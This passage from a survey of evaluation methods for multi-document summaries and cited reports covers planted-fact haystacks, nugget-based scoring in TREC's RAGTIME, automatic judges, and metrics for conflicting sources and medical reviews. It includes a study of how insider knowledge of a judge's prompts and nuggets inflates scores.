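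They chose GPT-4o with the shorter prompt, which cost about a forty-seventh as much as the annotators. Its correlation is much higher than the 0.37 from DiverseSumm, but the two aren't directly comparable because this judge decided whether a summary contained one specific fact, while the DiverseSumm judge graded whole summaries.

GPT-4o also overestimated coverage, by 6 points on average. Its overestimates ranged from 1 point for GPT-3.5's summaries to 10 for its own, although Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro overrated GPT-4o's summaries by just as much. A gap of a few points between systems is therefore weak evidence that their coverage differs.

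The next table shows results for three of the ten models. For the "relevant only" rows, the researchers used their plan to select about 15,000 tokens of documents with insights on the subtopic.

| Writer | Documents | Coverage | Citation | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | All | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | All | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Relevant only | 81.4 | 50.7 | 42.5 |
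| GPT-4o | Relevant only | 76.6 | 54.6 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Relevant only | 67.6 | 64.1 | 44.6 |
| Human annotators | Relevant only | 74.5 | 73.9 | 56.1 |

The human estimate of 56 comes from ten summaries by two professional annotators, who had up to two hours for each. Their scores were still rising slowly near the end of the sessions, and Laban and colleagues warn against treating 56 as an upper limit. The annotators scored higher on citation than all three models in the table. Their coverage was higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's but lower than that of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which received the same kind of selection.

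### Newer results

All these models are now obsolete. Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization*, later tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters on the haystacks. They scored the summaries with A3CU F1, an automatic estimate of how much the content units in a summary overlap with those in the reference. This metric combines precision and recall and doesn't measure citations, so its scores can't be compared with the coverage scores above. Llama 3.3 70B scored 31.9 with all the documents and 35.9 with the best automatic selection of relevant ones.

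*DRBench* (2025) plants facts in the files of invented companies, including emails, chats and spreadsheets, and asks AI agents to write reports. It also plants "distractors", plausible facts that don't help answer the question. It has 100 tasks with 1,093 expected insights. Recall is the share of expected insights that the report contains. Factuality is the share of the report's statements that the cited document supports, so a statement without a citation counts as unfactual. The table shows three commercial systems that received all the company files directly.

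| System | Insight recall | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (GPT-5) | 42.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini | 40.9% | 81.3% |
| Perplexity | 34.2% | 76.1% |

As on DiverseSumm, the systems wrote mostly supported statements but missed more than half of the expected information. Factuality and recall can also move in opposite directions. When a GPT-5 agent had to search for the files through the company's applications, a more elaborate planning step raised recall from 36.5% to 37.5% but lowered factuality from 72.1% to 62.3%. When the agent received the files directly, the same step raised both scores by about one percentage point.

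*DRBench* limits how much of the report counts instead of fixing the number of bullet points. The judge reads only the first n + 5 statements, where n is the number of expected insights, so copying out all the files would not achieve full recall. Recall also depends on how strictly the judge treats missing details. In one example, Llama 3.1 405B got no credit for writing that 85% of a grocer's transactions were linked to loyalty accounts, because it left out the date, the second quarter of 2024. *Summary of a Haystack* would probably have given that statement half credit. Human evaluators agreed with the judge on 91.3% of 264 statements (a kappa of 0.683).

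The same three systems avoided 96% to 97% of the distractors, but high avoidance scores are easy to get. The score is one minus the share of distractors that a report includes, so an empty report would score 100%. An early version of the researchers' agent avoided 96% of the distractors but found only 13% of the expected insights.

### Smaller sets without a fixed length

Belem and colleagues built their sets of 2 to 10 documents from the ten haystacks, using up to 500 sets of each size for news and for conversations. Since the original plan records which insights each document contains, they could derive the expected points for every set automatically. They asked five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B) to be concise but didn't say how many bullet points to write. They then averaged two measures over all summaries. One is recall, which is coverage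 with the expected insights as the content units. The other is what they call the "hallucination rate":

$$\text{"hallucination rate"} = \frac{\text{bullet points that match no expected insight}}{\text{all bullet points}}$$

GPT-4o-mini compared insights with bullet points in both directions, and the lower of the two labels counted. Partial matches counted as correct. Rejecting them would have changed the results by less than 5 points for news but by about 30 for conversations.

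The "hallucination rate" ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations. For most models it changed little as the sets grew, even though recall fell. An increase in errors could leave the rate unchanged, because extra documents also add expected insights for a bullet point to match. The average number of expected insights rose from 2.0 to 5.9 for conversations and from 5.2 to 9.2 for news. If only two insights are expected and each can match one bullet point, a summary with five bullet points has a rate of at least 60%, however accurate it is. With six expected insights, all five could match.

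The test with absent subtopics has a similar weakness, because it counted any answer other than "No insights found" as a failure, even a true statement about a neighbouring subtopic. Llama 3.1 gave the correct reply most often, in 71% of cases for news, and the number of documents affected it least.

### What the "hallucination rate" counts

The articles support all three claims in Summary A of the ferry example, but two of those claims match none of the five content units, so its "hallucination rate" would be 67%. Summary B's rate would be only 33%, although it includes an invented death and resignation. This rate is one minus focus, the precision score from *FFCI*. Treating it as a measure of unfaithfulness would make Summary B look more reliable than Summary A.

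Belem and colleagues argue that the insights should cover all the relevant content because GPT models wrote the documents from those insights. However, when they manually checked over 700 bullet points, all from two-document sets, they used the documents as well as the insights. The table shows how they classified the errors in the main news test.

| Model | Errors | Uninformative | Against instructions | Distorted | Fabricated |
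|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 62% | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47 | 79% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 60% | 72% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 60 | 53% | 87% | 36% | 3% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because an error can belong to several categories. Uninformative points include restatements of the subtopic and closing remarks. Points that violate the instructions are off-topic or repetitive. Distorted points misrepresent a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim. Fabricated points contradict the documents or have no support in them.

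The percentages correspond to about 7 fabrications and 49 distortions among 218 errors, so at most about a quarter of the errors were unfaithful. The share may be lower, because the distorted category includes points that mention only one of the groups a document names, which is closer to an omission. If a quarter also applied to the 20% to 45% range for news, 5% to 12% of bullet points would be unfaithful. DiverseSumm raters rejected about 9% of summary sentences on average.

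This is a rough estimate because it extends results from two documents to larger sets. The 75% figure comes from conversations, where the mix of errors may differ. But it isn't a rate of unfaithful statements, and Belem and colleagues conclude that the models were fairly faithful to the documents. When they asked the models only for points that two documents shared, 59% to 67% of each model's errors in news were points that weren't shared, and only about 2 of 225 errors were fabrications.

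They also tried to lower the rate by deleting bullet points from finished summaries. The simplest method kept only the first five, because later ones were less accurate on average. Other methods used a language model to remove points that were off-topic or repetitive, or that only paraphrased the subtopic. The table shows two of the results for GPT-4o's summaries of two news articles.

| Method | Change in "hallucination rate" | Change in recall | Change in F1 |
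|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first five points | −6.1 points | −4.7 points | +2.5 points |
| Remove off-topic points, strict version | −1.9 points | −8.6 points | −2.6 points |

No method changed F1 by more than 3 points for any model. Keeping five points probably worked best here because the average number of expected insights was 5.2, so the list ended up close to the right length. The strict filter removed many expected insights but hardly lowered the rate, which suggests that the model applying it was poor at recognising off-topic points.

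### Control and realism

Control over the documents makes some experiments easy, such as changing the documents' order. When Laban and colleagues moved the relevant documents to the end of each haystack, GPT-4o's joint score rose from 11.4 to 24.1. The facts and the number of documents stayed the same, so the order must have caused most of the change.

But the documents are simpler than real ones. Laban and colleagues generated each one independently, so none refers to another or updates an earlier report. Belem and colleagues note that the haystacks contain no contradictory insights, so nothing in them resembles the conflicting hospital figures in the ferry articles. Since every insight appears in at least five documents, the test also can't show whether a model would leave out a view found in only one. Every insight about a subtopic has equal weight, so the test doesn't address which ones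 matter most.

The planted list can also be wrong. Some insights in the news haystacks overlap, such as several about the shoe retailer Foot Locker relying less on Nike. Models tended to combine overlapping insights into one bullet point, which lowered their recall, although an editor might also have combined them. A generated document may also fail to match its label. In *DeepStress* (2026), which tests search agents on generated documents, annotators who checked a sample often judged documents meant to be factual as non-factual, but nearly always agreed with the non-factual labels. Laban and colleagues expect such errors to make a perfect joint score unattainable.

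Planting facts more elaborately can make a test harder. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find evidence for forecasts, such as an event that will affect future demand. The researchers split the evidence for each forecast across several documents and added 6,975 distractor documents, some about the wrong period or organisation. Most agents recovered less than 5% of the evidence, and more than 70% of their citations pointed to distractors. When the researchers pooled the original background texts from an existing forecasting dataset, agents found nearly all the evidence. The score on a planted-fact test therefore depends heavily on how its designers hide the facts. It can be used to compare systems on the same collection, but not to estimate how much those systems would cover in real documents.

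## Scoring cited reports drawn from large collections

In most of the tests so far, evaluators gave the model its source documents. A report generator has to find its own in a collection that may hold millions, then write a summary and cite the documents that support each sentence. Researchers call this combination of searching and writing retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Evaluators can't check a sentence against a million documents, so they check it only against the documents it cites. This measures citation support, which can differ from faithfulness. In the ferry example, Article 3 reports that nine passengers went to hospital. A sentence that gives this number and cites Article 2 is faithful but has no citation support.

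Omissions also become harder to explain, because a system may never have retrieved a document containing the missing fact, or may have retrieved one and left the fact out. Evaluators can partly separate these causes by changing only the search method. Dietz, Li and colleagues did this in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) with Crucible, a report generator that first writes a list of questions and then looks for answers in the retrieved documents. With four ways of choosing those documents, the share of expected information in its reports varied only from 0.58 to 0.62. However, the list of questions stayed the same, so the test doesn't show how much Crucible would omit if its first search missed part of the subject.

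### The ARGUE framework

Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, proposed a framework called ARGUE (Automated Report Generation Under Evaluation). It starts with a request that describes the reader's situation, the information they need and a length limit. A human assessor then writes nuggets, which are questions with sets of accepted answers, and links each answer to the documents that contain it.

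In their example, a Hollywood reporter wants to know when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each held the record for highest-grossing film, and what the studios did to bring audiences back. One nugget asks when *Endgame* took the record, and a report must match its answer to the right source. The answer "2019" is acceptable with any of seven documents, but "July 20, 2019" is acceptable only with one document and "July 21, 2019" only with another.

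The assessor also judges each sentence of the report:

| Type of sentence | Effect on precision |
|---|---|
| Cites a document that does not support it | Penalised |
| Has a supporting citation and answers a nugget | Rewarded |
| Has a supporting citation but answers no nugget | Ignored |
| Needs no citation, such as an introduction | Ignored |
| Needs a citation but has none | Penalised the first time the claim appears |
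| Claims that some information does not exist | Rewarded if a nugget records the absence, otherwise penalised |

The two main scores are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{rewarded sentences}}{\text{rewarded sentences} + \text{penalised sentences}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{nuggets answered with a supporting citation}}{\text{all nuggets}}$$

Mayfield and colleagues score a 16-sentence report on the two films. Five sentences earn a reward, none earns a penalty and the other 11 don't count, so precision is 5/5, or 1.0, though it reflects less than a third of the report. Three of the five rewarded sentences answer the same nugget, about the re-release of *Avatar* in China. The five sentences therefore cover only three of the five nuggets, and recall is 0.6. The report never gives the years in which *Avatar* first took the record and later regained it, although the reporter asked for them.

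Sentences that answer no nugget don't count, because Mayfield and colleagues treat nuggets as an assessor's opinion about what matters, and another reader might have wanted the extra information. Leaving them out avoids penalizing accurate points that match nothing on the list, as the "hallucination rate" in the previous section did.

The list of accepted answers for a large collection is necessarily incomplete. Assessors can search for answers themselves, read the top results from several systems, or use a classifier that learns from their judgements and suggests more documents. If an answer appears only in a document that none of these methods finds, a system that cites that document may get no credit for the answer.

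### Vital and okay nuggets

Nuggets date from 2003, when assessors used them to score answers to questions at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of shared tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A "vital" nugget must appear in a good answer, while an "okay" nugget is worth including but not essential. These two labels are a simpler way to record importance than the weights in the pyramid method, and only one assessor is needed to assign them.

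Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the procedure in a system called AutoNuggetizer. Its nuggets are short statements instead of questions. GPT-4o builds a list of up to 30 nuggets from the relevant passages, updating it repeatedly. It then labels each one as vital or okay, and the system keeps the first 20 in order of importance. Finally, GPT-4o decides whether an answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

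One test question was how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade. The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on one answer for five of the nuggets.

| Nugget | Importance | Included in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Fully |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more people | Vital | No |
| Rulers exchanged enslaved people for firearms | Vital | Partly |
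| Rulers' involvement was crucial to the scale of the trade | Vital | Fully |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly |

The main score, "Vital Strict", is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully includes. For these five nuggets, it would be 2/4, or 0.5. "All Strict" counts both kinds of nugget, so it would be 2/5, or 0.4. Neither score depends on citations, so both measure only coverage.

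Pradeep and colleagues tested AutoNuggetizer on 45 sets of answers from TREC's 2024 RAG track. Fourteen came from systems that received the same 100 passages per question, and 31 from systems that did their own searching. NIST assessors took about 2.5 hours per question to write nuggets from scratch, or about one hour to edit a list drafted by GPT-4o.

The fully automatic scores ranked systems much as the assessors did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.887 when assessors had edited GPT-4o's nuggets and 0.727 when they had written their own. The first figure may be higher partly because the drafts influenced the assessors. It was also calculated from 36 questions, while the second was calculated from 20. On a sample of 20 questions with edited nuggets, tau was 0.826, so the number of questions explains only some of the difference.

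Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. The average tau for a single question was 0.490 with edited nuggets, and it rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o only matched the human-edited nuggets to answers and didn't write its own list. An evaluator could therefore use the automatic scores to compare systems, but not to find out why one answer failed.

GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors. On the same edited nuggets, it marked 27% as fully included and 19% as partly included, compared with 36% and 7% for the assessors. Strict scores give no credit for partial matches, so GPT-4o's were lower.

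### Four phases of assessment in RAGTIME

TREC's RAGTIME track applied ARGUE to reports drawn from four million news articles, one million each in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes its first year. Systems wrote two reports for each request, one of up to 2,000 characters and another of up to 10,000. In one request, an archaeologist wanted to know the main theories about how Machu Picchu was built. Participants submitted 61 runs, each containing one system's reports on all the requests.

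NIST assessors judged the short reports for 34 requests in four phases:

1. **Document relevance.** They read up to three of the documents cited in each report sentence and the top three results from each search system. They graded the documents and wrote down useful facts in English.
2. **Nugget creation.** They decided which questions a good report should answer for this reader, then turned the facts into questions with accepted answers. Each request had an average of 16 questions.
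3. **Citation assessment.** They compared each report sentence with every document it cited and recorded full, partial or no support.
4. **Nugget matching.** They compared 24,399 sentences with the nuggets and found that 9,485 mentioned at least one.

The third phase required 25,032 judgements, but assessors made only 17,071 because of an error in distributing the work. GPT-5 Mini supplied the other 7,961, or 32%. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81.

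To see how much these substitutes mattered, Lawrie and colleagues recalculated the scores twice, first treating all missing pairs as unsupported, then treating them all as supported. The table shows how closely each ranking of runs matched the published one.

| Assumption about the missing pairs | Tau for sentence support | Tau for nugget coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All unsupported | 0.905 | 0.998 |
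| All supported | 0.482 | 0.818 |

The coverage ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the support ranking depends heavily on GPT-5 Mini's verdicts. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that the model was very strict. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the check on 1,000 pairs, because nearly equal precision and recall normally mean a judge accepts about as many pairs as people do. The missing pairs may have included more bad citations.

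### A nugget counts only if its sentence has support

RAGTIME's two main measures are:

$$\text{sentence support} = \frac{\text{sentences that every cited document fully supports}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

$$\text{nugget coverage} = \frac{\text{nuggets answered in at least one supported sentence}}{\text{all nuggets}}$$

Under the first rule, a sentence fails if any one of its citations fails. This is much stricter than the maximum rule of many automatic checkers, which accept a claim if any one document supports it. Adding a second, weaker source can therefore lower the score, and a sentence that combines facts from two documents fails even if it cites both.

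The ferry summaries show how much this can matter. Suppose each sentence cites the most suitable articles and the five content units serve as the nuggets. No single article fully supports any of Summary B's three sentences.

| | Faithfulness | Coverage | Sentence support | Nugget coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 3/3 | 1/5 | 3/3 | 1/5 |
| Summary B | 4/6 | 4/5 | 0/3 | 0/5 |

Summary B includes four of the five content units but gets credit for none of them. Under RAGTIME's rules, it scores lower than Summary A on both measures. This may be reasonable for readers who need to verify every statement, but it means a low nugget coverage score can come from bad citations as well as omissions.

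### Human scores in 2025

The table compares five runs. The automatic scores come from Auto-ARGUE (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025), a version of the framework in which a language model replaces the assessors. RAGTIME ran it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the human-written nuggets.

| Run | Human nugget coverage | Human sentence support | Automatic nugget coverage | Automatic sentence support |
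|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC State, las_ag_round_robin | 0.232 | 0.312 | 0.426 | 0.732 |
| Organisers' extractive baseline | 0.227 | 0.550 | 0.498 | 0.771 |
| Johns Hopkins, Crucible (cru-ablR-PlaidX) | 0.178 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.934 |
| GenAIus, genaius-question | 0.124 | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.653 |
| Central South University, v1_qwen | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.223 | 0.004 |

Lawrie and colleagues report that the highest human coverage was 0.227, though their results also include the NC State run at 0.232. Either way, the best system got credit for less than a quarter of the nuggets.

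The Crucible run had the highest human sentence support, while the NC State run had the highest coverage but less than half as much support. With 16 nuggets per request, the two runs differed by less than one nugget in coverage but by about one sentence in three in support, so most readers would probably prefer the Crucible reports. The NC State reports may well have mentioned many more nuggets in sentences that failed the citation check, but the published scores don't show how many.

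The organisers' baseline scored near the top on coverage and had the best combined F1 score, ahead of participants' more elaborate systems. Its label suggests that it copied sentences from the sources, which would make it easier to cite a document that fully supports each sentence.

The 2024 NeuCLIR track, RAGTIME's predecessor, had a similar imbalance. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) covers 51 runs that wrote English reports from Chinese, Persian or Russian news. The best ARGUE precision was close to 0.9, but the best nugget recall was below 0.5. At best, about 30% of citations pointed to documents relevant to the request. Precision could still be high because ARGUE ignores well-supported sentences that answer no nugget.

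The two tracks used different requests, documents and nuggets, so the fall in the best coverage from nearly 0.5 to 0.23 doesn't show that systems became worse. The nugget lists, which had about 14 questions each, also missed some of what the best reports contained. NeuCLIR assessors recorded supported, crucial facts that the lists should have included, averaging 0.55 per report for Russian, 1.57 for Chinese and 1.89 for Persian.

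### Why the automatic scores were higher

Auto-ARGUE usually gave much higher scores than the assessors did. For sentence support, this is probably because its judge was more lenient. For nugget coverage, the two calculations also seem to have followed different rules, although Lawrie and colleagues define them the same way.

The last run in the table had automatic sentence support of 0.004, and its team's short reports averaged about seven sentences, which implies roughly one supported sentence in all 34 reports. If only supported sentences could earn credit for nuggets, the run's automatic coverage would have been close to zero, but it was 0.223. Auto-ARGUE must therefore have given credit for nuggets in sentences that failed its own support check. This difference in how nuggets are credited, rather than leniency, may explain part of the gap between 0.498 and 0.227 for the organisers' baseline.

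Human and automatic scoring agreed better on the ranking of runs than on the scores themselves. Tau between the two rankings was 0.663 for sentence support and 0.549 for nugget coverage, which means they ordered about 83% and 77% of pairs of runs the same way. A version of tau that gives less weight to swaps between nearly equal runs was lower, at 0.521 and 0.417, so near-ties don't explain the disagreement.

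Human nugget coverage agreed more closely with Auto-ARGUE's F1 score (0.704) than with its nugget coverage (0.549). This fits the explanation above, because human coverage and automatic F1 both depend on citation support, whereas automatic coverage seems to depend on it much less.

The long reports had only automatic scores because human assessment would have cost too much. With five times as much space, the highest automatic coverage rose from 0.500 to 0.644. Lack of space had therefore limited coverage, but over a third of the nuggets were still missing by this generous measure.

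### Nuggets written by a language model

RAGTIME's automatic scores still needed people to write the nuggets. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, tried to automate that step too. Their system works in three stages:

1. A language model summarises each retrieved document in its original language, then writes one to six English question-and-answer pairs from the summary.
2. The system groups questions that mean the same thing and merges their answers. "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" and "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" become one nugget that accepts either 305 feet or 93 metres.
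3. A classifier that learned from human-written nuggets scores each question on 19 criteria, such as clarity and relevance to the reader's goal. The system keeps the top 20.

They tested the nuggets by using Auto-ARGUE to look for them in RAGTIME reports. The table shows tau for comparisons with two rankings, one from Auto-ARGUE using human nuggets and one from fully human assessment.

| Source of the nuggets | Auto-ARGUE with human nuggets | Fully human assessment |
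|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.578 |
| DoGMaTiQ with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.734 | 0.505 |
| GINGER, an earlier system | 0.640 | 0.421 |
| Random choice from DoGMaTiQ's questions | 0.591 | 0.372 |
| DoGMaTiQ's most common questions | 0.541 | not reported |
| DoGMaTiQ with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.505 |

The second column suggests that most of Auto-ARGUE's disagreement with the human ranking comes from how it matches nuggets to reports, not from how the nuggets are written. With human nuggets, Auto-ARGUE reached a tau of only 0.578 with the human ranking, and automatic nuggets lowered that to 0.505. On NeuCLIR, automatic nuggets lowered tau by less, from 0.630 to 0.586.

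Choosing the questions that came up most often worked worse than choosing at random. This agrees with the hospital study described earlier, in which repetition in a patient's notes hardly predicted what a doctor would include. GINGER's nuggets were easier to satisfy than human ones, which raised every system's score and made the best systems harder to tell apart.

Li and colleagues attribute the Llama nuggets' low figure of 0.319 to circularity. Ten of the RAGTIME runs came from Crucible, which also used Llama to write questions and then built its reports around the answers. Those runs received inflated scores when Llama wrote the test nuggets. Yet the Llama nuggets agreed with the fully human ranking as well as the Claude nuggets did. This may be because human coverage scores also ranked the Crucible runs higher than Auto-ARGUE did, though because of their better citations. A version of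 tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking was still higher for the Claude nuggets, at 0.383 against 0.287.

### Scores inflated by knowledge of the test

Crucible's developers worked closely with the people who ran NeuCLIR and built Auto-ARGUE, and used this position to study how much inside knowledge could raise a score. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) modified Crucible in two ways and tested it on 19 NeuCLIR requests with nuggets that people wrote without a language model's help.

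The first change gave Crucible the judge's prompts. Before assembling a report, it ran Auto-ARGUE's checks on each candidate sentence and discarded the sentences that failed. In the separate paper on Crucible's design, these checks raised automatic citation support from 0.595 to 0.932, while nugget recall fell from 0.584 to 0.562. An evaluator who saw only the citation score would think the reports had improved greatly and would miss the small drop in coverage.

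The second change gave Crucible the real nuggets in place of the questions it would have written. Nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. With both the nuggets and the prompts, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. Dietz and colleagues do not regard these results as real achievements. When they compared an ordinary report with a modified one on the same request, they could not agree which contained more relevant facts, though one of them found the modified report's citations more trustworthy.

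RAGTIME provides a larger check on the citations, with nine Crucible runs that have both human and automatic scores for sentence support. Auto-ARGUE scored them 0.83 to 0.96, but human assessors scored them only 0.49 to 0.64. The automatic scores were therefore much too high, although Crucible's citations were probably better than those of other systems, since its runs received the four highest human scores in the track. Even in the run that human assessors scored highest, more than a third of the sentences failed, so only the automatic scores support the claim by Lawrie and colleagues that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks.

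Developers can gain this kind of advantage without leaked files, because Auto-ARGUE's prompts are public and a system can guess some nuggets unaided. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible wrote the same question as the human assessor, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Such matches would become more common if a language model drafted the official nuggets, as in AutoNuggetizer, because report generators could use the same model.

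Dietz and colleagues recommend blinded evaluation, in which developers submit their software to a platform that runs it on hidden data. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a platform, TIRA, for a benchmark that compares automatic judges with each other. Hiding the nuggets protects against copying but not against good guesses. For RAGTIME's 2026 edition, the organisers planned a task that would measure guessing directly, in which systems submit predictions of the questions a report should answer and assessors match them with the official nuggets. A system that does well may be good at identifying what readers need, but the same skill could also raise its nugget score without improving anything the nuggets don't measure.

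## When the sources disagree

Suppose one article reports that an explosion killed 30 people and another reports that it killed 47. A checker that requires only one supporting document would accept either "The explosion killed 30 people" or "The explosion killed 47 people". Either sentence alone would falsely suggest that the sources agree on the death toll.

The same checker would probably reject the accurate sentence "Reports of the death toll vary from 30 to 47" because neither article supports it alone. The table shows how both sentences score under different rules.

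| Rule | "The explosion killed 30 people" | "Reports of the death toll vary from 30 to 47" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful if one document supports it | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| Faithful if one document supports it and none contradicts it | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| Faithful if the documents support it when read together | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| Coverage, with each figure as a content unit | 1/2 | 2/2 |

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, treat false consensus as a failure of faithfulness. They argue that it comes from how a model combines information, not from missing information. The wording of the sentence supports their view, since it presents as settled something the documents leave open.

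The summary could be called incomplete because Article A supports the sentence, and adding the second figure would fix the problem without removing anything. A rule that rejects every contradicted claim would also count a correct claim as unfaithful if one outdated document contradicted it. In the ferry example, Article 1's figure of six hospital patients may be an early count. A summary that gave only Article 3's later figure of nine would fail under that rule, though many editors would accept it.

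Both scores can also miss a false consensus. If the list of content units includes the fact that people died but not how many, "The explosion killed 30 people" gets both full coverage and full faithfulness under the one-document rule. An evaluator who cares about disagreement therefore needs to count it separately.

### Counting contradicted claims

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, compare each claim with each document and label the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. They then calculate two scores, for which lower is better:

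$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\text{claims that some documents support and others contradict}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} \frac{|D_c^-|}{|D_c^+| + |D_c^-|}$$

N is the number of claims, and D<sub>c</sub><sup>+</sup> and D<sub>c</sub><sup>−</sup> are the documents that support and contradict claim c. The claim "The explosion killed 30 people" has a CS-C of 1 and a CS-R of 0.5. If nine articles instead of one put the toll at 47, its CS-R would rise to 0.9. CS-R also penalises invented claims. In the ferry example, Article 3 contradicts the death reported in Summary B and no article supports it, so the claim has a CS-R of 1 but doesn't count towards CS-C.

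The labelling works well. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method correctly labelled 90% of 1,280 conflicting examples and 98% of 1,013 others. Splitting a summary into claims causes more trouble. "Article A reports 30 deaths, and Article B reports 47" might become two claims, each of which contradicts one article. The summary that reports the disagreement would then have a CS-C of 1, the same as the false consensus.

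This problem makes a test of recent models hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues asked the models for three-paragraph reports on 100 contested topics. GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C was 0.513 with a plain prompt and 0.502 with detailed instructions to attribute information and note conflicts. The detailed instructions raised Qwen3-32B's score from 0.539 to 0.558. The models may have ignored the instructions, or followed them by writing the kind of attributed statements that the metric penalises.

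### Conflicts in DiverseSumm

Another approach is to have people list the conflicts first and then check whether a summary reports them. Guan did this for CAMS, a summariser that merges equivalent claims from different articles. An entailment model flags contradictions between claims that are similar or share a name or number, and CAMS has a fixed policy of reporting both sides.

The test used all 245 stories in DiverseSumm. The dataset's existing questions and answers weren't enough to identify conflicts, because two articles can answer a question differently without contradicting each other. Guan defined a conflict as two documents giving mutually exclusive values for one attribute of one event, such as two death tolls for the same explosion. Two annotators labelled the conflicts, with a kappa of 0.65. A summary "surfaced" a conflict if it stated both values and attributed each to a document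 that gave it. A system's score was the share of labelled conflicts that its summaries surfaced, so it couldn't raise its score by avoiding disputed subjects.

| System | Conflicts surfaced | Sides attributed correctly | Differing facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMS | 61% | 73% | 58% |
| Attribute First, which selects source passages before writing | 22% | 55% | 47% |
| Language model that writes and cites in one step | 18% | not reported | not reported |

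The first two columns are hard to reconcile. If a conflict counts as surfaced only when both attributions are correct, attribution accuracy among surfaced conflicts should be 100%. The 73% must therefore cover a wider group, perhaps every case where a summary mentioned both sides.

All three systems used Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, so the 18% is evidence that a recent model's summaries can hide most disagreements. In another dataset's articles about a drug recall, the company blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, while government investigators traced it to the company's own plant. The one-step summary mentioned only the supplier. Some of the gap between the systems may come from their instructions, since Guan describes the one-step prompt only as a request for a summary with citations.

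### What medical studies show together

When news articles give two different death tolls, a summary can report both without choosing between them, but a medical evidence review usually has to state an overall finding. Suppose two trials with 40 patients each find that a drug improves a symptom score by 10 points, while a trial with 800 patients finds no improvement. The simple average is 6.7 points, but weighting each trial by its number of patients gives 0.9 points. A checker that requires only one supporting study would accept both "the drug works" and "the drug does not work".

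How often a finding is repeated is also a poor guide here, since two of the three trials report a benefit. Listing all three results would cover the findings fully, but a doctor still wouldn't know what to conclude. The summary has to state both the combined effect and the strength of the evidence correctly.

Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, tested whether automatic scores can detect such errors. They collected 4,658 summaries by ten systems, covering 470 reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews healthcare evidence. The systems had read the abstracts of the studies in each review, and the reference summary was the reviewers' own conclusion. Annotators answered eight questions about 597 summaries from six of the systems:

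- whether the summary was fluent;
- whether it matched the reference on the patients studied, the treatment and the outcome measured (three questions);
- what effect the reference and the summary each reported (two questions);
- how strong a claim the reference and the summary each made (two questions).

Five raters also made 452 comparisons between pairs of summaries, each time choosing the one that better reflected the reference. The table shows how different methods ranked the six systems, with 1 as the best.

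| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Human: patients, treatment, outcome | Human: direction of effect | Human: pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| BART baseline | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

ITTC-2 had the highest ROUGE score but was the worst system at reporting the direction of the effect. SciSpace had the highest BERTScore, but the raters ranked it last. The ROUGE ranking has a rank correlation of −0.66 with the human ranking on patients, treatment and outcome, and 0.03 with the pairwise ranking.

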